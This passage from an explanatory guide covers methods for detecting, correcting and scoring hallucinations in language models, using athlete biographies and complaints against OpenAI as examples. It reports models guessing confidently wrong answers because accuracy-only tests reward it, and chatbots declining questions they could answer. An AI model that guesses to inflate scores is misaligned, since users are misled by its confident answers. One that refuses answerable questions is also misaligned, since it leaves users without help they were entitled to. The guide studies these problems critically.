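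The models had therefore made claims that they could identify as false in another context. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a model committing too strongly to its early mistake. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the same effect as one of association, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer makes related false output more likely.

In the Małysz example, a model that has written "gold" might add that it was Poland's first Olympic title in ski jumping since Wojciech Fortuna's in 1972. Fortuna's title is real, but the added claim makes sense only if Małysz won gold.

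Zhao and colleagues' test with planted errors showed that snowballing doesn't affect every later claim. The risk is greatest for claims that explain or elaborate on the false one. A checker who finds a false championship title should therefore reread everything that depends on it, such as the year, the opponent and any claim that it was a first.

The figures of 67% and 87% come from early 2023 models and from questions chosen because the models often failed them. The figures also measure only the share of mistakes caught. A model that rejected every claim would score 100%, so judging how useful such a check is also requires the false-alarm rate.

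In Chain-of-Verification, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2023, the model writes a draft, plans questions that would test its claims, answers those questions and then revises the text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the approach as a model checking its own facts before it finalises an answer.

In the stricter versions, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, which reduces the risk of snowballing. If the draft is in the prompt, the model can copy the word "gold" from it through attention. Without the draft, the model has to recall the medal again from the name and the event.

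The wording of the question can also reveal the draft's answer. "Did Małysz win gold on the large hill in 2002?" repeats the error it should test. Asking "Who won the three medals on the large hill at the 2002 Winter Olympics?" avoids this and provides two other names to check. Writing "Really?" under the draft is worse than asking either question, because in the test by Choi and colleagues it led models to abandon right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones.

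Asking about a detail in a separate question removes the influence of the draft but adds no new information. If the model has stored the wrong medal, or has no medal stored, it may well answer "gold" again, even after thinking.

### Reading signals inside the model

Someone who runs the model, or can at least see its token probabilities, has other evidence. The simplest method is to measure the probability the model assigns to a claim, but this depends heavily on how common the words are, so a true sentence about an obscure ski club can score lower than a false one about the World Cup.

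Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, reduce this problem by scoring the same sentence twice, once after an introduction that describes a true statement and once after one that describes a false statement. For a claim $y$, the evidence is

$$E(y) = \log q_{\text{true}}(y) - \log q_{\text{false}}(y)$$

where each $q$ is the probability the model gives to the claim after that introduction. Rare words lower both probabilities, so much of their effect cancels out. A sigmoid then converts the evidence, adjusted for sentence length, into a confidence between 0 and 1.

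Srey and colleagues' method needs no training. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 on true and false statements in English, while a simpler method, which uses the probability that the model answers "True" when asked about the claim, scored only 0.62. Comparing the probability of "True" with that of "False" raised the simpler method's score to 0.74, and both methods averaged 0.69 across eight languages. Srey and colleagues' method scored just 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai, so good results in English don't justify using it on biographies in another language.

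The classifier in *Inside-Out* showed that a model's vectors can contain more information than its probabilities. Researchers call such a classifier a probe, and they have to choose which vector it reads. A long answer has hundreds of tokens, and most, such as "the" and "was", have little to do with whether the answer is true.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that the signal is strongest at the tokens that carry the answer. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", those are the tokens of "Hartford", because changing them would change whether the answer is right. In the Małysz text, they would be the tokens of "gold".

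The table gives AUROC scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| What the detector uses | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer words, no probe | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the whole response | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the last token of the answer words | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The probe at the end of the question does fairly well before the model has written anything, perhaps because the vector there reflects whether the model can answer questions of this kind. The signal then weakens and peaks again at the answer words. For Llama, probing the answer words is only slightly better than probing the last token, so the exact position matters more for some models than others.

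These probes transfer badly to other kinds of questions. Orgad and colleagues trained each probe on one of ten question sets and tested it on the others. Most scored above chance, but they rarely did better than the model's token scores, which need no training. Transfer worked best between tasks that use similar skills, such as recalling trivia and recalling facts about films. A probe trained on general factual questions might therefore work for athletes' birthplaces, but there is little reason to expect it to work for medal rankings, which require comparison.

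Repeated errors are also hard to detect with probes, though less so than with semantic entropy. Tan and colleagues' probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors when trained and tested on the same kind of question. Adding a second probe, which read a different model's vectors as that model processed the same answer, raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.93, which further supports asking a second model.

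#### Flagging invented details in long text

Most of these tests use short answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to mark doubtful names, dates and citations while a model writes a long text. For the vector $h_i$ at token $i$, the probe calculates

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The score of a name or date is the highest $p_i$ among its tokens. The highest score is a better choice than the average because an error may be in a single token. In "born in 2002", for instance, only "02" may be wrong.

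To get training data, researchers had models write detailed answers to thousands of prompts, including requests for biographies. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and labelled each name, date or other detail as supported or not.

A simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers by Llama 3.3 70B. A version that also trained a small set of additional weights inside the model reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. If developers accept false alarms on 10% of the correct details, the better version finds 72% of the invented ones.

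Suppose a biography contains 20 such details, one of them false. At those rates, the probe would flag about two of the 19 correct details and have a 72% chance of flagging the false one. Someone who checked only the flagged details would look up two or three instead of 20, but would miss the error more than a quarter of the time. The probe is therefore useful for deciding what to check first, but it doesn't replace checking the whole text before publishing it.

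Obeso and colleagues found that, on long texts, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long ones, however much data they had. Transfer between models worked much better. A probe trained on one model could usually detect errors in another model's text almost as well as in its own model's. In principle, a user could run an open model over text from a closed chatbot and use a probe to check the open model's activity for signs of errors. However, the five models tested had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the probes did worse on text by the larger ones.

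The main limitation is that many false claims contain no invented detail. In "Lewandowski won the World Cup with Poland", the player, the tournament and the country are all real, but the claim connects them falsely. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed for such errors. It still catches some of them, because the labelling program sometimes marked a whole phrase when it couldn't attribute the error to one name. Claims about titles an athlete never won often have this form, so when a probe doesn't flag a famous athlete's honours, that is only weak evidence that they are correct.

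*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that replacing the linear probe with a small neural network improves token-level detection. A better classifier may extract more from the vectors, but if the model has firmly learned the wrong medal for an athlete, the vectors may contain little sign of the error.

### Searching for each claim and revising the answer

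Search can find errors that every internal check misses, because the evidence comes from outside the model. FActScore and SAFE use it to score an answer. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, go a step further and rewrite the answer using what the search finds. Their program works as follows:

1. It splits the answer into atomic claims and replaces pronouns with names.
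2. It searches Google for each claim and keeps the top three results.
3. A language model judges whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and whether the passages agree with one another.
4. The program combines these judgments into a probability that each claim is true. A claim starts at 0.5 and counts as false if it ends up lower. If it stays at 0.5, it counts as unverified.
5. A model rewrites the answer, using the passages to correct the false claims and leaving out the unverified ones.
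6. The program scores the new version and repeats the process until the precision is high enough or stops rising.

In step 3, a passage found for one claim can count for or against another. A results page that lists Ammann as the winner would count against Małysz's gold medal even if the program found it while checking a different claim. However, the number of comparisons rises quickly. Six claims with three different pages each give 18 pages and 108 comparisons between claims and pages, not counting comparisons between pages.

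Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the program on explanatory answers from VELI5, a dataset they built from questions on Reddit. About half of the answers were deliberately false ones written by a model. The table shows average factual precision with each of four models running the program.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.93 |
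| Granite 4.0 Small | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The average gain was 0.21. These scores make the program look somewhat better than it is, because the same tool chose which claims to change and measured precision. Any claim the tool wrongly accepts is counted as correct both before and after the revision.

Human review gave less favourable results. In 30 revised answers, the program had corrected 67.4% of the false claims but lost 27.7% of the correct ones. The original answers contained an average of 2.3 false claims and 4.4 correct ones, so a typical revision fixed about one and a half errors and lost about one true claim. That may be worthwhile for a poor draft, but at the same rate, a biography with seven true claims and one false one would lose about two of the true ones.

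Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also corrected 183 biographies by ChatGPT, and a much simpler method did almost as well as FactCorrector. It ran one search for the original question and told a model to revise the biography using only the results. They report relative gains, on a scale where an increase from 0.50 to 0.80 counts as 0.46. Averaged over the four models, the simpler method gained 0.385 and FactCorrector gained 0.39. People with Wikipedia pages are easy to search for, which probably explains why FactCorrector's checks of each claim added so little.

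When the models revised the biographies from memory, without any search, precision improved with Llama and Mixtral, hardly changed with Granite and fell considerably with gpt-oss-120b. The models were revising an existing draft, so this doesn't test separate questions like those used in Chain-of-Verification, but it is a good reason not to just tell a chatbot to "fix any errors" in a biography.

The results were also weaker for answers that were already mostly accurate. On history answers with a precision of about 89% or more, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' program changed precision very little, and the other methods lowered it more often than they raised it. An answer with a single false detail belongs in this group, and revising it can correct only that detail but could introduce errors into many others.

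#### How search introduces errors

A search can return a page that is wrong, out of date or about someone else. To measure the effect of misleading pages, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave their program 100 true claims from Wikidata, each with one passage that supported it and one that contradicted it. The program was supposed to leave the claims unchanged. According to a judge model, it preserved the meaning of 60% to 97% of them, depending on which language model it used.

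The damage should be smaller in practice, because ordinary searches don't pair every true claim with a false source. But even when models revised the claims from memory alone, only 17% to 40% of the claims kept their meaning, which suggests that asking a model to rewrite a correct sentence is risky in itself.

Checking claims with web search also produces errors when nobody has planted misleading pages. To test their labelling program, Obeso and colleagues reworded passages from Wikipedia and inserted errors. Claude Sonnet 4 with web search found 80.6% of the 904 errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. If those rates held for a biography with 19 true claims and one false one, the model would wrongly flag about three true claims and have about a one-in-five chance of missing the false one.

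Athletes' names and competitions are easy to confuse, so a page can seem to contradict an answer when it is about something else. A page about "the World Cup" could mean a season-long ski jumping contest or a football tournament. A page that calls Małysz a "champion" may refer to his world championship titles, and one that mentions his 2002 bronze medal is about the normal hill. It is therefore worth reading the source before changing the answer, since only some contradictions mean the answer is wrong.

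### Removing doubtful claims

A program can delete doubtful claims instead of correcting them, by scoring each claim and keeping only those above a threshold. Conformal methods set the threshold using answers that people or models have already labelled as true or false, and they come with a statistical guarantee.

Suppose a developer has 99 labelled biographies and wants at least 90% of new ones to contain no false claims. For each labelled biography, the developer records the highest score among its false claims. Keeping only claims that score above this number would remove every false claim from that biography. The developer then sorts the 99 numbers from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the threshold.

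A new biography also has such a number, although nobody knows it yet. If the new biography comes from the same source as the others, its number is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined order. In 90 of them it is no higher than the threshold, so filtering removes all the false claims. In general, for a tolerated risk $\alpha$,

$$P(\text{the filtered answer contains a false claim}) \le \alpha$$

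This holds even if the scores are inaccurate. Poor scores only raise the threshold, which removes more true claims along with the false ones. Suppose the claims in the Małysz text score as follows: "former ski jumper" 0.99, "born in 1977" 0.96, "born in Wisła" 0.93, "four overall World Cup titles" 0.88, "gold in 2002" 0.85 and "two medals in 2010" 0.74. A threshold of 0.90 removes the false gold medal, but also the true claims about his four World Cup titles and two 2010 medals. The remaining claims are all true, but they leave out the results he is known for.

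The guarantee holds on average over many people, not for each biography. A system could meet a 90% target by being right 99% of the time about three-quarters of its subjects and 63% of the time about the rest. The guarantee also assumes that new requests resemble the labelled ones, so if the threshold was set on people with Wikipedia pages, it does not cover players in a regional league. Finally, it relies on the labellers' judgement of what is false.

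*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of filtering with a method that accepts or rejects whole answers. The second method multiplies the scores of all the claims in an answer and accepts the answer only if the product is high enough. Eight claims that each score 0.95 give a product of 0.66. If one of them scores 0.4 instead, the product falls to 0.28, so a single doubtful claim can lead to the rejection of an otherwise good biography. The method must then return another version or a statement that the model doesn't know the person.

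The experiment used 682 people from the FActScore dataset. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 20 biographies of each person, GPT-4o scored the claims, and GPT-5.4 labelled them using the person's Wikipedia article. Without filtering, about 40% of the biographies had no false claims. Both methods met the higher targets, but they lost more content as the target rose.

Filtering removed claims from nearly all biographies, and at high targets little of each was left. The new method gave refusals for the people Llama had the least information about and left the other biographies at nearly full length. Among answers that contained any claims, the new method's biographies contained more of them, and a judge model rated them as more complete and helpful. When the ratings included refusals, filtering scored higher, because the judge model rated a heavily cut biography above a refusal.

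A refusal counts as free of false claims, so a system that refuses half of all requests can meet a 90% target even if 20% of the biographies it writes contain an error. Emmenegger and colleagues found that biographies from their method were slightly less likely to be entirely true than filtered ones. The error rate among actual answers is therefore a better basis for comparing such systems.

Obeso and colleagues measured the loss in a simpler setting. They stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever a probe's score passed a threshold and had it reply that it didn't know. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe improved accuracy on the questions the model still answered, but reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

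### Checking a short athlete biography

If a text makes fewer than about ten claims, looking up every one is probably quicker than running any of the automatic checks. The following procedure uses a chatbot only to find likely errors and suggest what to look up.

1. List the text's atomic claims, such as "Małysz won gold on the large hill at the 2002 Winter Olympics".
2. Put the claims that could do harm first, then ranks, records, totals, titles and awards. If there isn't time to check the whole list, leave out the claims at the bottom or don't publish them.
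3. If the text is long, open a new chat without the draft and ask open questions about the claims near the top. Ask each one three to five times, and ask a model from another company too. Move any claim on which the answers differ up the list, but don't cross a claim off because they agree.
4. Look up each claim in a source that would show if it were false. For a medal, use the official results of the event, which name all three medallists.
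5. When a source contradicts a claim, make sure that it refers to the same person, competition, event and date. If two good sources disagree, give both values or leave the detail out.
6. Change only the words that are wrong. In the example, "took gold" becomes "took silver". Then reread any sentence that depended on the old claim.
7. If a chatbot makes the change, compare its version with the list from step 1 to see whether any true claims have disappeared or new ones have appeared. Look up the new ones.

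## Scoring and training models to leave out what they do not know

A checker has fewer errors to find if the model leaves out doubtful claims. Training can teach a model to do this, as the frequent refusals of Gemma 4 12B in Brzezinka's test suggest, but many models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this guessing to how developers score models.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

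Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining even when $p$ is small, as with a stranger's birthday.

Test scores affect training indirectly, because developers use them to choose between models, training data and methods. If two versions of a model differ only in whether they express uncertainty, the one that always guesses will score higher.

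Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions give a 3 or 4 to replies that don't help the user, and a 5 or 6 to fair replies that contain factual errors or hallucinations. A biography with an invented title could therefore score higher than an honest refusal.

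They propose taking points away for errors. For a chosen threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero when $p(1-t) > t(1-p)$, which simplifies to $p > t$. Answering therefore pays only if the answer is more than $t$ likely to be right. The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at $t = 0.75$ and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but its own formula gives 3.)

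Partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentive. If correct answers earn 1, errors earn 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.75, a model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

### The rule applied to two OpenAI models

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One asks when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues use the set to compare two small OpenAI models from 2025. The last three rows of the table show the models' scores under the rule, in points per 100 questions.

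| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score at $t = 0.5$ | −4 | −51 |
| Score at $t = 0.75$ | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, but it made almost three times as many errors. A penalty of 0.04 points per error cancels its lead, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who would accept an answer with a 4% chance of being right.

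Both models score below zero at both thresholds, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would score higher. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted. It guessed far less than o4-mini, but still too often for a user who wants answers that are more likely right than wrong.

In a later rerun, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini the questions as usual, and it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. When they told it that only right answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so abstaining had mostly held back wrong ones. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate than o4-mini, which scored 20.2%.

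### The experiment in the *Nature* version

*Nature* published the research on 22 April 2026 with a new experiment. Its main proposal is the "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question itself. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, as students do in exams. Kalai and colleagues want such rules added to existing tests, because they think a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

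In a test of a simple way to reduce errors on SimpleQA, each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers with and without this check, when the question didn't mention scoring. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

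| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

For every model, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones. It lowered GPT-5's error rate by 30 points and its accuracy by seven. A leaderboard based on accuracy would still have ranked all four models lower with the check than without it.

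Stating the rule helped even without the check. With a 1-point penalty stated in the question, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. The models also abstained more as the stated penalty grew, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points. It is therefore worth asking a chatbot to include only facts it is 90% sure of, but those facts may be right much less than 90% of the time.

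The experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage a useful remedy. It doesn't show how much of today's guessing comes from leaderboards, or whether models would improve if the leaderboards changed.

### Objections to the threshold rule

People usually want an answer, so a chatbot that often declines to give one may lose users to one that always names a birthplace, regardless of what leaderboards reward. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests with no stated rule are closer to ordinary use. Developers still have to choose a default threshold for those users, and an open rubric doesn't determine what it should be.

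The rule also assumes that a model can estimate its chance of being right. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its answers when only 60% are right. At $t = 0.75$ it will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question ($0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$).

Restraint and good calibration don't necessarily go together. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote 3,000 questions that models should be unable to answer reliably. The questions were about invented entities, events after the training data ended, very obscure facts, or values missing from a document in the prompt. The researchers gave the questions to 14 models with thinking turned off, and separately asked each model how confident it was.

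A combined score for restraint and calibration ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models could find information that a document did contain. Models that held back more were not reliably better calibrated when they did answer, but with only 14 models, the test could have missed a moderate relationship. It also can't detect excessive caution, because a model that declined every question would get a perfect score for restraint.

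Good calibration isn't enough either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it got every answer wrong and gave each one a confidence of 0%.

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use. In Kalai and colleagues' examples, an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. Similarly, guesses are acceptable in a pub quiz about footballers but not in a published claim about a doping ban. Tests can account for this by stating the threshold in each question, which lets developers score the same model at several thresholds.

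However, this scoring penalizes all errors equally, so dating a doctorate one year too early loses as many points as inventing an award. Its three categories of right, wrong and abstained also don't account for hedged answers, such as those with "possibly" or "I would guess". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and describe their categories as deliberately simple.

### Leaving out single claims from a long answer

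SimpleQA asks for one fact at a time, so a model can either answer or abstain. A biography contains many facts, and declining to write it because of one doubtful detail would also leave out the facts the model knows. Kalai and colleagues define an error as all-or-nothing, which doesn't suit a biography, and they note that counting the falsehoods would be more natural.

One way to extend their rule is to score each claim. For an answer with $S$ true claims and $F$ false ones, the total is

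$$S - F\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The Lewandowski answer, with seven true claims and one false one, scores 6 at $t = 0.5$, 4 at $t = 0.75$ and −2 at $t = 0.9$. A reader with the strictest of these standards would be better off with no answer, even though this one's factual precision is 87.5%.

Suppose the model could estimate its confidence in each claim, with these invented results: 0.30 for the World Cup title, 0.70 for the two FIFA awards, 0.88 for Poland's scoring record and 0.95 for each of the other five claims. Leaving out every claim below the threshold gives:

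| Threshold | Claims left out | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | World Cup title | 7 of 7 |
| 0.75 | World Cup title, FIFA awards | 6 of 7 |
| 0.9 | World Cup title, FIFA awards, scoring record | 5 of 7 |

A rule that required 50% confidence in the whole answer would do much worse. If the claims are independent, the chance that all eight are true is only 14%. Even after the model deletes the World Cup title, the chance that the other seven are all true is 48%, so the rule would still reject the entire text.

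Omission also has a drawback, because the claims left out at 0.9 include some of the player's best-known achievements, as in the filtered text about Małysz. For a little-known athlete, omission might remove most of the biography.

Readers also can't see what a model has left out. If a biography lists no individual awards, they may conclude that the player never won one. A sentence such as "I'm not sure which individual awards he has won" prevents this and shows them what to look up. Such sentences are particularly useful where an omission could mislead, as with a doping case or a lost title.

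The model has to make this choice before it writes "with Bayern Munich and the", because it then has to name another title. If it reasons before answering, it can list possible honours and drop the doubtful ones before it starts the sentence. Otherwise, it has to end the sentence after "Bayern Munich" to leave them out.

### Training a model to abstain

The most direct method teaches a model to say "I don't know" using questions that the same model has failed:

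1. Ask the model a large set of questions with known answers, several times each.
2. If it usually answers a question correctly, pair that question with the right answer.
3. If it usually fails, pair the question with "I don't know" instead.
4. Fine-tune the model on these pairs, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of examples.

The training examples have to match what the model can answer. If a developer reused a small model's failures to train a large one, the large model would learn to decline questions it could answer. Training a small model on a large model's examples would teach it to attempt questions it can't answer correctly.

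Size alone doesn't determine how well a model abstains. Şenol and colleagues cite a study in which some fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters abstained better than base models with 70 billion. Kalai and colleagues point out that abstaining can be easier for a small model, because one that has learned no Māori can decline any question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

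Training models to decline can reduce some errors more than others. In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, Llama learned to decline much more slowly when the wrong answer came from a strong association with the name. A title wrongly credited to a famous athlete is more likely to be this kind of error, so the training may be least effective against the errors that readers are most likely to believe.

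Şenol and colleagues cite research showing that chatbots trained on human preferences can decline questions they could answer while confidently answering others they should decline. They also cite a study in which training improved both abstention and helpfulness, so better abstention doesn't always make a model less helpful. Any report of fewer errors should include the number of correct answers lost, because a model can avoid all errors by declining every question.

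Some of the questions a model fails involve facts it has stored but can recall only by thinking. A developer who collects failures with thinking turned off would label these questions "I don't know", and might teach the model to give up on facts it could have recalled. Collecting the failures with thinking turned on should reduce this risk.

#### Fine-tuning on new facts

An alternative to teaching a model to decline is to teach it the missing answers. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning a model on a mixture of questions it could already answer and questions it couldn't. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it made more errors on questions it had previously answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as a hallucination rate that can fall at first and later rise.

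A plausible explanation is that, as well as teaching a fact, each such example trains the model to give a specific answer that it couldn't have recalled, and the model may then do the same on other questions. New facts can also displace old ones, as Zucchet and colleagues found.

For a developer who wants a chatbot to cover last season's results, supplying them through search is therefore better than fine-tuning the model on a list of them, because it avoids the problem. If fine-tuning is necessary, stopping before the model has fully memorised the new facts limits the damage, but the model then won't recall all of them.

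#### Rewards that penalise false claims

In reinforcement learning, a reward for right answers only, such as the one Yang and colleagues used to improve recall, gives the model no incentive to abstain. If each wrong answer also subtracts $t/(1-t)$, guessing raises the expected reward only when the guess has a probability above $t$ of being right.

For biographies, rewarding precision alone encourages very short answers, like those of the most precise model in Amatya and colleagues' comparison. Rewarding $S - F\,t/(1-t)$ instead encourages the model to include every claim that passes the threshold. But it also rewards padding, because "Lewandowski is a footballer" counts as much as a claim that he won a league title. The reward therefore needs some measure of relevance.

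The reward can only be as good as the checker that labels the claims. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects a share $e$ of true claims. A claim that is certainly true then earns on average

$$(1-e) - e\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

If $e$, the share of true claims the checker rejects, is 10% and the penalty is 9 points, a true claim earns zero points on average, so the model gains nothing by stating even a fact that is certain. At 15.8%, the false-alarm rate of Obeso and colleagues' labelling program, a penalty of 9 would teach a model to write nothing, while with a penalty of 3 a true claim would still earn 0.37 points on average. A developer should measure how often the checker rejects true claims before raising the penalty.

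### Short-question scores in late 2026

SimpleQA's 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is newer and penalizes errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) to measure both recall and abstention. Its questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities.

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the threshold rule at $t = 0.5$. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy and corrects faulty ones. On average, models score two points lower on this version.

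The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right, including partial answers and abstentions:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{abstained}}$$

The number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions is a rate that can rise even if a model makes no additional errors. A model with 20 wrong answers and 20 abstentions has a rate of 50%. If it learns to answer ten of the declined questions correctly, it has improved, but its rate rises to 67%.

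The table therefore shows wrong answers as a share of all questions. The scores for the two current models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1, come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The scores for the older models are for the original questions. Those for GPT-5.5 come from the blog Live in the Future, and those for Gemini 3 Pro Preview come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Where a source gives only some of the figures, the others are calculated from them, so the rows may not add up to exactly 100.

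| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54 | 41 | 5 | 88 | 13 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score because it made less than a quarter as many errors. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Carbon would score around 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. The two would tie at a threshold of about 0.35. So Fable 5.1 is better for someone who wants as many leads as possible and will check them, and Carbon is better for someone who will rely on the answers.

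Claude Opus 5.5 came second, with a net score of 48. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was outside the top three on net score, so it answered no more than about half of the questions correctly and was wrong on only 2% to 4%. Artificial Analysis attributes the model's progress partly to fewer hallucinations (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google was offering both Gemini 4 models only to selected users at the end of October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

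Scores have improved greatly within a year. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. Much of the later gain came from fewer wrong answers. Between the two Gemini rows, accuracy rose by about five percentage points, while wrong answers fell from about 41% of all questions to about 5%.

Not every new model abstains more. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) listed a hallucination rate of 48% for Claude Fable 5 in June, compared with about 69% for Fable 5.1 in October. The questions changed between June and October, and the settings may have too, but the rise is a good reason to check the error rate of each new version. The same post gives 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2, both large open models, so size doesn't explain the differences.

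These rates don't apply directly to sports biographies. The questions are deliberately difficult, and a model may do much better on a famous footballer's career or worse on a regional champion's.

Leaderboards have begun to change in the direction that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in the latest version of its main index, and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. Although accuracy counts for twice as much, blind guessing doesn't help a model's score if non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and five wrong, and abstains on 35. If it guessed on those 35 and got seven right, its higher accuracy would add 0.7 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12.5% to 100%, which would subtract 4.4 points.

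Artificial Analysis has also adapted multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, by adding an option to decline. The original exam was one of the nine tests that gave no credit for "I don't know".

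## Correcting a false statement about a real person

Abstention can prevent some new false claims, but a person whom a chatbot already describes wrongly will want that description corrected. A clerk can fix an athlete's birth date in a sports federation's database by changing one field, and every later query will return the new date, but a language model has no such field. Two complaints against OpenAI show what a company may offer instead.

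### A wrong birth date and an invented murder

ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, according to *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) by noyb, a privacy group in Vienna. The group's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024.

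Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could block output on prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him.

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure and who asked ChatGPT who he was. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) reproduces the full answer. ChatGPT wrote that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third, and been sentenced to 21 years. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but he does come from Trondheim, the town in the answer, and have three sons, with an age gap close to the one ChatGPT gave. The Decoder reported that the source of these true details was unclear. Chance could explain some of them, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, but probably not all.

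Both complaints rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which also applies in Norway. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable" step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. In Holmen's case, noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. It also suggested a fine.

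OpenAI sent Holmen a template reply. It later said that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT, which it had since updated, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. OpenAI also warns users that output may be inaccurate. noyb argues that a warning doesn't remove the legal duty. That seems right, but the law requires only reasonable steps, and what is reasonable depends on what a developer can do to a model.

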